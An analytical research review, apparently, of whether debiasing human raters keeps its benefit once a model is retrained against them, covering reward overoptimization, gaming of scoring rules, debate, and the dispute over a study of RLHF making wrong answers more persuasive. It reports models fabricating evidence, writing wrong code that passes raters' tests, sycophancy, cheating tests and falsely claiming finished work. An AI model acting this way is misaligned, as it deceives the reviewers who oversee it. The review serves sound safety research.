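In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of rating data. It grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per question, and the predicted curve fitted closely. By the formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%, so reward models may remain imperfect copies for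 a long time.

However, all of these gold scores stand in for raters' approval, and raters can approve wrong answers. A developer who sees new ratings falling will sensibly go back to the point where approval was highest, whether or not the raters were right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Debiasing raters is meant to reduce that mismatch, so the overoptimization curves can't show whether it works.

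### Noisy raters and limited search

A rater who accepts 10% of wrong answers may always accept the same ones, perhaps because they contain a plausible quotation. Or she may pay too little attention one time in ten, whatever the answer contains.

If her errors are random lapses of attention, selection can't exploit them. A wrong answer that passed once has only a 10% chance of passing again, so the protocol could keep its full 30-point benefit however many candidates the selector tries. If her errors depend on the answer, the selector can find the wrong answers that reliably pass. Most raters probably make both kinds of error, and training can still exploit the consistent part, though it needs more ratings to separate that part from the noise. In a noisy version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues assigned labels partly by chance, so that about a third differed from the gold model's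 actual preference. The gain from optimization still grew with the amount of data in much the same way.

It would be useful to show each wrong answer to several debiased raters to see whether they accept the same ones. A 10% false positive rate is much more worrying if the same few answers deceive most of the raters than if the acceptances are scattered at random, because the next round of training can reinforce answers that consistently deceive raters.

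Candidates are also less independent than the formula assumes, because answers to one question tend to share the same weaknesses. Suppose the debiased rater accepts half of the wrong answers on a fifth of the questions, and none on the rest because she finds the decisive line in the story. She still accepts 10% of wrong answers on average, but best-of-64 now gets one past her on only about 20% of questions, compared with 99.9% in the original example. A protocol that lets raters reject every wrong answer on some questions therefore protects against optimization far better than one that makes wrong answers somewhat less likely to pass on every question, even if both perform the same in a test on fixed answers.

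Limiting search helps in a similar way, but only if wrong answers that the rater accepts are very rare. If the debiased rater accepted one wrong answer in 1,000, best-of-64 would find one it accepts only about 6% of the time. With 8,192 candidates, the search would almost always find one. Lowering the rate from 40% to 10% still leaves it far too high for a limit on search to help, and training that carries successful tricks from one question to the next weakens any such limit.

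### An argument about where errors collect

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that training on human feedback optimizes research to look correct to its reviewers, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are especially concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect that training the judges and giving them better procedures would help, but probably not enough.

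Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the concentration this argument predicts. They cite evidence that current models make serious errors on hard tasks. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. Those figures measure how often the models misbehave, but not whether training has shifted their errors towards the ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also concede that many current errors are "relatively easy to catch", and say only that optimization could make them harder to spot over time.

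Even if the prediction is right, it covers two different outcomes. Suppose 50 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a rater accepts 20 of the wrong ones. Training might correct the 30 errors she catches and leave the other 20 alone. Or it might leave all 50 answers wrong and make the 30 she used to catch persuasive enough to pass. In both cases, the remaining errors are all ones she misses. But in the first case, the model gives 80 correct answers instead of 50 and misleads her no more often than before. In the second, it has only become more persuasive, and she accepts 50 wrong answers instead of 20.

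## What happens when the model is retrained against debiased raters

Which of these outcomes retraining produces depends on how the protocol changes what raters respond to. A deliberately simple model makes the possibilities easier to compare. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of three features:

score = a × confident tone + b × apparent thoroughness + c × evidence of correctness

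Each weight is how much the score rises when the answer has one more unit of that feature. Tone and apparent thoroughness are surface cues, as is any evidence that a wrong answer can fake. Evidence of correctness is evidence it can't fake, such as how well the answer fits the rest of the story. People don't literally add up features like this, but researchers describe reward models similarly. For instance, *Reward Bias Substitution* measures how much a reward model relies on each feature by fitting a weighted sum to its scores.

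### How each protocol might change the weights

Accountability gives a rater a reason to try harder but no new information about the story. She puts more weight on evidence if she uses the extra effort to search the text, but she may also put more weight on apparent thoroughness if she uses it to read the model's paragraph more closely. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable participants made more use of both relevant and irrelevant details.

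A rater who must justify her rating has to find something she can write down. A confident tone gives her nothing to write, so its weight in her ratings should fall. Copying a quotation or line number is the quickest way to complete the form, so the weight on apparent thoroughness probably rises. The weight on correctness rises only if she also checks that the quotation supports the answer, which takes longer than checking that it exists.

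Consider-the-opposite helps if the rater can find the reason that counts against the answer. In the story case, she would have to notice a sign of mutiny. But the model can bring up the mutiny first, by writing that the crew grumbled in harbour but stopped once the ship sailed. When she has to write on the form why A might be right, she already has both a reason and a rebuttal to it. A good correct answer would also address the main objection, so she can infer little from the rebuttal about whether B is right.

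### The same protocol before and after retraining

Suppose first that the model can't answer the question correctly, and that only the two cues affect its ratings. Unaided raters give confident tone a weight of 3 and apparent thoroughness a weight of 1. Training can change the answers only by a limited amount, so let the squares of the changes in the two cues add up to at most 1. The change is then a vector of length at most 1, where a length of 1 is one unit of effort.

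Because effort is measured in squares, each further step towards a confident tone uses up more of the limit than the one before. KL divergence behaves the same way under simple assumptions. If the cues are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, shifting their means by a vector of length d gives a KL divergence of d²/2, so one unit of effort equals half a nat.

The best change is proportional to the weights, which are 3 for tone and 1 for thoroughness, so training adds 0.95 units of tone and 0.32 of thoroughness. This raises the score by √(3² + 1²), or 3.16.

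The protocol now changes the weights to 1 for tone and 2 for thoroughness. Under these weights the old answers gain 1.58, down from 3.16, so a study on fixed answers reports a 50% fall. Retraining then shifts the answers to 0.45 units of tone and 0.89 of thoroughness, which raises their gain to √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. This is only 29% below the original gain.

These figures are scores, but a company cares about how often raters accept answers. Suppose the chance that a rater accepts an answer is σ(score − 2), where σ is the logistic function that reward models use. Unaided raters then accept 76% of the wrong answers. Debiased raters accept 40% of the same answers, but 56% of the wrong answers from the retrained model. Debiasing therefore lowers acceptance by 36 percentage points when the answers are fixed and by 20 after retraining.

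The example lies between two extremes. If a protocol halved both weights, the score would fall by 50% on fixed answers and stay 50% lower after retraining, because the original direction would still be the best one. If a protocol swapped the weights, giving tone 1 and thoroughness 3, the score would fall by 40% on fixed answers but return all the way to 3.16 after retraining. The two protocols would look similar in a study on fixed answers, even though only the first protocol's benefit would survive retraining. In geometric terms, halving the weights shortens the vector of cue weights and swapping them turns it, and retraining undoes only the effect of turning.

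This calculation assumes that training uses the whole unit of effort. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, the size of the change is proportional to the weights, so training changes the answers less when raters reward cues less. In the example, the retrained answers would then gain 1.58, the same as the old answers, and the study on fixed answers would have given the right figure. But a developer who sees approval drop may well train for longer or relax the penalty. Regaining the full 3.16 from the debiased raters takes a change of length √2, which has twice the original KL.

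### When correctness can earn approval too

Now suppose the model can answer correctly, and unaided raters give evidence of correctness a weight of 1. When the model has one unit of effort to divide among three features, each feature's share of the squared effort is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Weights on tone, thoroughness and correctness | Score from the two cues after retraining | Units of correctness | Correctness's share of squared effort |
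|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 (unaided) | 3.02 | 0.30 | 1/11 (9%) |
| 1, 2, 1 (only the cue weights change) | 2.04 | 0.41 | 1/6 (17%) |
| 1, 2, 3 (correctness also counts for more) | 1.34 | 0.80 | 9/14 (64%) |

On the old answers, either version of the protocol halves the score from the cues. After retraining, that score is 32% lower if the protocol changed only the cue weights, and 56% lower if it also gave correctness more weight. A study on fixed answers can therefore overestimate or underestimate a protocol's effect. It can't measure how much effort training will shift from cues to correctness when raters give correctness more weight.

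There are three possible outcomes:

- The cues shift. If the protocol only moves weight from one cue to another, the wrong answers change style and the model is no more accurate. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, the share for correctness is still 1/11.
- Deception becomes costlier. If the cue weights shrink and the weight on correctness stays the same, wrong answers win less approval for the same effort. The model may not become more accurate, though. The share for correctness rises to 1/6 in the table, but under a KL penalty of fixed strength this happens only because training puts less into the cues. The amount of correctness doesn't change.
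- Being right becomes the cheapest way to win approval. This happens when a unit of effort earns more through correctness than through any cue.

The change to the third outcome may be sudden. If total effort is the sum of the effort spent on each feature, rather than the sum of the squares, training puts all the effort into whichever feature raises the rating most per unit of effort. That would be tone in the first row of the table, thoroughness in the second, and correctness in the third.

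Lamparth and colleagues' experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* looks like a case of shifting cues. They trained a three-billion-parameter model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes, though accuracy may have fallen directly because the answers were shorter. Sycophancy didn't change detectably and multiple-choice accuracy held up, so the pressure didn't move to every available weakness. The experiment is only indirect evidence about human raters.

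The same paper proves more generally that successful correction, a shift to another cue and overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of answers, even if researchers know the true quality of each answer. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the trained model's own answers, including cues that nobody meant to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none for which all the necessary measurements had been reported. Even with those measurements, researchers can rule out a shift only to the cues they tracked.

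Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion is inevitable. They adapt an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers neglect the tasks that their employer can't measure. If the evaluation drives 80% of an AI system's behaviour, a quality that the evaluation misses keeps only 20% of its proper weight and gets too little effort. The proof assumes that every evaluation misses something, which seems safe, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is in general. The same equations also imply that effort on accuracy rises when raters give accuracy more weight, so a protocol could be well worth using even if some distortion remains.

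### When the model is unable to be right

In the table, a unit of correctness is no harder to produce than a unit of confident tone, but in practice it is often much harder. If it takes three times as much effort, a weight of 3 has the same effect as a weight of 1, and the share for correctness in the table's last row falls from 9/14 to 1/6. As the effort required grows, the share approaches zero. When the model can't answer a question correctly, all the effort goes into cues, however much raters value correctness.

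*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people who face a cut-off score and can either improve or manipulate their results. Whether they improve or manipulate depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two options. When improvement takes too much effort, everyone who responds manipulates. Moving the cut-off changes who responds, but not how they respond. A protocol that only makes raters more suspicious moves the cut-off in this way.

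Debiased raters may still catch wrong answers that the model can't improve. Answer B conflicts with the rest of the story, so suppose its evidence score is −1. After optimization against unaided raters, B scores 3.16 − 1, or 2.16. With debiased weights of 1, 2 and 3, the evidence counts three times as much, and B scores 2.24 − 3, or −0.76, even after retraining. If raters gave a zero to answers where the model admits it doesn't know, training would now favour the admission over B.

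But this works only if the rater finds the conflict. If she misses the decisive line in 5,000 words of text, the evidence term is zero, and B scores 2.24 and beats the admission. So on hard questions, a protocol has to help raters find evidence as well as make them value it.

Being right can also take less effort over time. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) compares a single test with a series of tests in which people keep some of what they learned. In a single test, nobody improves if improving takes more effort than gaming. In a series, the effective effort of improving is multiplied by (1 − βγ), where βγ reflects how far ahead people look and how much they retain. If improving takes twice as much effort as gaming and βγ is 0.6, the effective effort is 0.8 of that for gaming, so a suitable rule can encourage improvement. A language model that learns to read stories carefully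 also keeps that skill for later questions, but it keeps persuasive tricks too, and ordinary RLHF scores each answer without regard to future rounds.

### People who game a known rule

Computer scientists have studied how people respond to scoring rules since well before RLHF became common. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by counting those books, parents would soon buy books they didn't read. They describe this as a game in which one player, Jury, announces a rule for accepting people. The other player, Contestant, then changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than what he gives up to change them. Jury should therefore choose the rule that works best after Contestant has responded, even if another rule fits the original data better.

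For example, suppose every family values a place at the school at the price of 100 books, and the school wants families that already own more than 200. If it demanded 300, families with 200 or fewer wouldn't bother, because they would have to spend at least as much as the place is worth. But a family with 220 would have to buy 80 books it has no use for. Similarly, if raters demanded more supporting quotations, correct answers would need padding to pass. The school's demand also works only because books cost money. A language model can add another quotation with almost no extra computation, so demanding more of them would separate right answers from wrong ones only if relevant quotations were much harder to find for wrong answers.

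Finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to choose a good one for some kinds of gaming cost. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when they had the costs somewhat wrong and there was only a little gaming. This suggests that a rough idea of how the other side will respond may be enough to design a protocol.

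Keeping the raters' protocol secret offers little protection, because outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. In RLHF, the developer trains the reward model on the raters' decisions, and so can't hide the protocol from the training process.

In this game, Jury cares only about Contestant's original features, so any change Contestant makes is gaming. The game therefore leaves out the possibility that the model responds to stricter raters by answering correctly, which is what the durability view predicts.

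### When a rule makes people improve

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) allow for real improvement as well as gaming. For example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, while an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating earns more points than studying if only the test counts, but the student studies if both count equally, because an hour of studying then earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

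The best theoretical argument for the durability view may be that a correct answer does well on many checks at once, whereas a wrong answer needs a separate trick for each. If an answer is correct, the quotations support it, the obvious objections fail, and other passages agree with it. A justification requirement and consider-the-opposite might therefore work together even if the model could get past either one alone.

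Kleinberg and Raghavan state the exact limit of this argument. No grading scheme can get the student to only study if she can match the results of an hour's study with less than an hour of cheating and copying combined. With the numbers above, she would need 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total, so a suitable grading scheme can still work. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, she would need 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, and no weighting of the test and homework would work. For AI answers, the question is whether one fluent paragraph can easily satisfy all the checks. If the same misleading quotation can be used both to fill in the justification form and to answer the obvious objection, adding a second protocol gains little.

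Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A change is gaming if it alters the score but not the quality the score should measure, and improvement if it alters both. In their example, an employer favours programmers with many contributions to open-source software. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages empty contributions if good programmers merely happen to contribute more.

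Rewarding only a by-product of quality can still improve quality, provided that it is easier to raise both together than to raise the by-product alone. For example, raters who reward relevant quotations could make the model more accurate if such quotations are easier to find once the model has picked the right option. If it is easier to take a line out of context, the same rule rewards deception.

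Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. Experiments can solve such problems, but observation alone generally can't. This fits the cue model, where ratings of today's answers can reveal the weights but not how hard it is for the model to be right. Finding out how the model responds to a protocol requires training it against raters who use that protocol.

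### Revising the protocol again and again

If the wrong answers take on a new style, the company can revise its protocol and train again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. It calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky makes him more likely to default. Strategic classification is a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the general theory requires the data to respond smoothly to the rule but assumes nothing about what people want. The theory therefore suits a language model, which can adapt to raters through training whether or not it has aims of its own.

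In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the benefit to applicants is linear in their features and that changing a feature carries a penalty proportional to the square of the change. Each applicant's features then shift in proportion to the scoring rule's weights, as answers do in the cue model when the penalty has a fixed strength.

Repeatedly refitting a rule to the data it produces provably leads to a stable rule if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the rule. If the response is too strong, the process may never settle. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the rule predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Refitting then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A company could get stuck in a similar cycle if it keeps writing new instructions against whichever cue misled raters the month before, with the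 instructions targeting tone, then thoroughness, then tone again.

A protocol is stable if the current answers give nobody a reason to revise it, but a different protocol might have led to better answers. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable choice is close to the best one under fairly strict conditions, but nobody has checked whether those conditions hold for raters.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic result for strong feedback. He supposes that outcomes depend on both a stable signal and the model's own prediction. For example, a video's views depend on its quality, but also on the site's prediction, because the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If the feedback has a strength of 3, ordinary refitting makes the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of 6 on large predictions, the effect of the starting point shrinks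 to 3/7 of its size in each round, and the predictions settle on a scaled-down copy of the stable signal. If correctness were the only thing that consistently influenced raters, whatever the model did, repeated training could similarly find it. But a constant liking for confident answers would also be a stable signal, so a protocol would have to make correctness the larger part of what stays constant in raters' verdicts.

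*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of retraining. Overoptimization shrank as new reward models were trained on the latest answers, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some always remained. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, the simulation used a gold reward model in place of human raters, so it can't show what happens to the raters' own mistakes.

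### Making the procedure tolerate errors

Another approach accepts that raters will keep making some systematic errors and adapts the procedure to those errors. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to do this for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One system, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. A long argument breaks down into small questions, and people answer some of them.

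In the proposal, Bob may replace the human answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions with whatever he likes. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up whichever answers he replaced. If her case that the crew threatened mutiny rests on one sentence, Bob can overturn the judge's reading of it, but if it rests on several independent passages, he may not be able to overturn enough of the readings. To keep Bob's choices from changing during the debate, the procedure freezes a copy of him beforehand and asks the copy which human answers it rejects. It also tests the copy on sample questions to check that it rejects no more than a fraction ε of the answers.

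The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Nobody has to know which questions those are, but the fraction has to be defined over a particular set of questions. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters trained to win could steer towards that 1%, and most of the human answers in a debate could then be wrong even though the original estimate was right. Training on ratings creates the same problem when it shifts the model's answers towards ones that raters misjudge.

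Bob might be able to reject every human answer that matters and still stay under the limit, because the questions that bear on why this captain turned back are a tiny fraction of all questions. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her case without human answers. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and it is less clear what happens with realistic ones.

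Estimating ε is also hard, because many of the questions have no known answer. Researchers could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time, at least on questions where extra effort gives better answers. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second method gives no assurance that people's errors stay below ε.

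A debiasing protocol could make the proposal more practical by lowering the error rate. Bob would then need less power, and more sound arguments would survive. To use a protocol this way, researchers would have to measure the error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask, and again whenever training changes those questions.

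## Evidence that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

The calculations so far used invented acceptance rates. Wen and colleagues measured real ones by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. People accepted far more of the wrong answers afterwards, although the model had become no better at the task. Critics have since found problems with the training setup, and these affect the story questions most.

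### Stories and programs, before and after training

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues started with a small version of Meta's open model Llama 2 and taught it to pick an option and argue for it. They then trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people who had unlimited time to judge arguments about such stories. The general one had learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read two models' answers and vote for the better one.

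For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check programs. People mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in a standard benchmark and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

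Thirty-five raters judged the story answers. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per answer with the story in front of them. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No rater knew whether an answer came from the trained model, and none judged the same question twice. Story raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programming raters earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

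| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than random guessing.

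The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. If one rater judged each answer independently, the change in the rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are hard to explain by chance. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the story raters and 90% of the programming raters, so the rises don't come from just a few gullible people.

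Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Story raters used their full three minutes both times. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The confidence ratings are less trustworthy. Raters chose 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. On the programs, a rater who was guessing would earn an average of $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

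The raters had some of the safeguards that a debiasing protocol would add. The form had a box below the verdict for the rater's reason. During a practice phase, the researchers read these reasons and dropped 10 of the 45 story raters hired, mainly for low accuracy and for agreeing blindly with the model. They kept only half of the 20 programmers. The remaining raters knew or could guess that someone read their reasons, and they earned more for being right. The story raters still accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

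No group worked without the box, so this doesn't show that requiring a justification is useless. The box came after the verdict, when people tend to defend what they have just decided, as Tetlock and colleagues found with accountable participants. The training also didn't use these raters' verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the gain from requiring a justification, either on fixed answers or after retraining.

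### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the model invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Sometimes the model argued for one option and then chose the other. After training, its invented evidence supported its conclusion, it argued consistently for one option, and the gaps in its logic were harder to spot. On a question about academic publishing, for instance, the trained model defended the wrong option with fabricated statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree.

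The trained model also became better at choosing real passages to support wrong answers. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. They are robots, but the model argued for aliens and quoted lines from the story that seemed to fit. The rater accepted the answer because it "provides the evidence needed".

Requiring the rater to give a reason didn't help in this example, because the model's argument supplied one. Checking that the quotations were real wouldn't have helped either, because the problem was what the model left out. Asking for a reason to think the Belphins were robots might have worked better, because the rater would have had to go back to the story for evidence that the argument didn't contain.

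The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests, but the rater recognized that it was wrong.

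The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests instead. Many raters first looked for code that would crash on unusual inputs, which the trained model wrote less often. The reward didn't depend on readability, so the less readable code may be a side effect of training.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for true correctness, and they report the results in an appendix. Raters judged this model on 160 of the questions. It had become more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make wrong answers persuasive, and a reward closer to the truth does less damage. This supports the durability view, though debiased raters would supply a reward somewhere between the two.

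The comparison is easier to interpret for the programs than for the stories. Rewarding only the choice of option did not improve the arguments, so story raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Some of the difference in false positives may therefore be due to weaker writing. On the programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

### The dispute over the story questions

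Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the reward models scored the question, options and argument without receiving the story. The language model received a story cut to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question.

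This is like showing the model only the first page or two of the captain's story, asking why he turned back many pages later, and having someone who hasn't read any of it mark the answer. On most questions the model could only guess, and the reward model had no text to check the guess against. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The released model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

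In the cue model, this is the case where being right is out of reach and training can only improve the surface cues.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an option. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasize evidence and marked which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

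This large reversal favours the durability view. When the model could answer correctly and the reward model could check its answers, training on a score made the model more accurate.

But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and no raters judged the new answers. They showed that the model made fewer errors, but its remaining errors could still have become more convincing, which they didn't test. Suppose the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. With the original accuracies, accepted wrong answers would grow from 22% of all answers to 35%. With the repaired setup's accuracies, they would shrink from 24% to 20%, because the model would give far fewer wrong answers. A company might reasonably prefer the repaired model even if each of its errors was harder to catch.

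It is also unclear which repair mattered. Chandna and colleagues removed the missing text again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so learning to answer correctly clearly required the full story. But reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't come back. They conclude that the original effect is fragile, which seems fair. But the result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since this time the text was missing and no hacking occurred. Their definition also excludes cases where approval rises and accuracy doesn't change, which is roughly what happened with the original raters.

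In the appendix experiment, the model rewarded for correctness may also have received the shortened stories. If it did, it improved despite them, so the truncation can't fully explain why accuracy stayed flat under the other rewards. Much of the reason would have to be that the reward model didn't have the story.

Wen and colleagues replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They argued that a reward model that doesn't see the text imitates a rater who has only a few minutes and can't check a long text properly. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

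The reply is a good defence of an experiment on weak supervision, but a weaker defence of the claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline. A rater with three minutes can search the story for the word "signal", but the reward model wasn't given the story. The paper also didn't explain why the story was left out. A table in its appendix does omit the story from the reward model's inputs, but readers could hardly have worked out the setup from it, because the table also omits the story from the inputs of the language model, which did receive part of it.

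It is undisputed that raters who had the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained against a reward model that had never received the story. The style that persuaded this poor substitute for a rater therefore also persuaded people who had more information. This matters for any debiasing protocol because a model can mislead debiased raters without being trained on their judgments.

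The programming result is more reliable than the story results, although it also has faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this setting, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

The 24-point rise on the story task doesn't reliably predict how large the effect would be in a well-built pipeline, because the model mostly couldn't reach the right answer during training. Some real tasks pose the same problem, such as questions beyond a model's ability, but a company wouldn't choose to withhold the source text.

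Debiasing raters can do less to improve a reward model that never receives the story they read. Suppose a protocol gets raters to find the line about the mutiny, and they correctly reject the paragraph for B. Without the story, the reward model can't connect the rejection to that line. It can only learn which features of the paragraph predict rejection, and these will often be other surface cues.

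### A preference for agreement

Sycophancy differs from a fabricated quotation as a cue because it depends on what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in ratings that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features to the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

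With cues this weak, optimization could either reduce or increase sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues found both effects. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to select the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers conformed less to users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their errors. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated more of users' errors and tailored its feedback more to what they said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so human ratings can't be its only source.

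"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports a test of raters on answers selected to persuade. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers prompted a model to agree convincingly with the user, generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers, without internet access or a debiasing protocol, then compared it with a truthful reply that explained the mistake. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the truthful one 45% of the time.

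The researchers optimized against a stand-in and also told the model to mislead. The experiment shows that untrained judges can fall for heavily selected falsehoods, but not that ordinary training would produce them. The workers were also judging someone else's misconception, which should have made the task easier than it would be for a user who believes it.

In one variation, Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model something like a protocol by placing a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it scored. Selecting answers this way produced fewer sycophantic ones than using the unmodified reward model. On the hardest misconceptions, even an oracle that always preferred truthful answers selected sycophantic replies in about a quarter of cases, because none of the 4,096 candidates corrected the user. The ordinary Claude 2 reward model selected sycophantic replies in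 about three quarters of cases.

Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than it had appeared. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had an AI grader score how far answers in three collections of ratings agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

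The collections differ most when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project asked for ratings partly explains the difference. Anthropic's crowd workers judged as if they had written the request themselves, Chatbot Arena's visitors voted for whichever answer they liked, and Community Alignment was designed to study people's values.

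If they are right, changing the rating procedure can weaken a cue before any reward model learns it, which is what debiasing is supposed to do. But the three projects also used different people, prompts and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rating procedure, let alone the effects of accountability, justification or consider-the-opposite.

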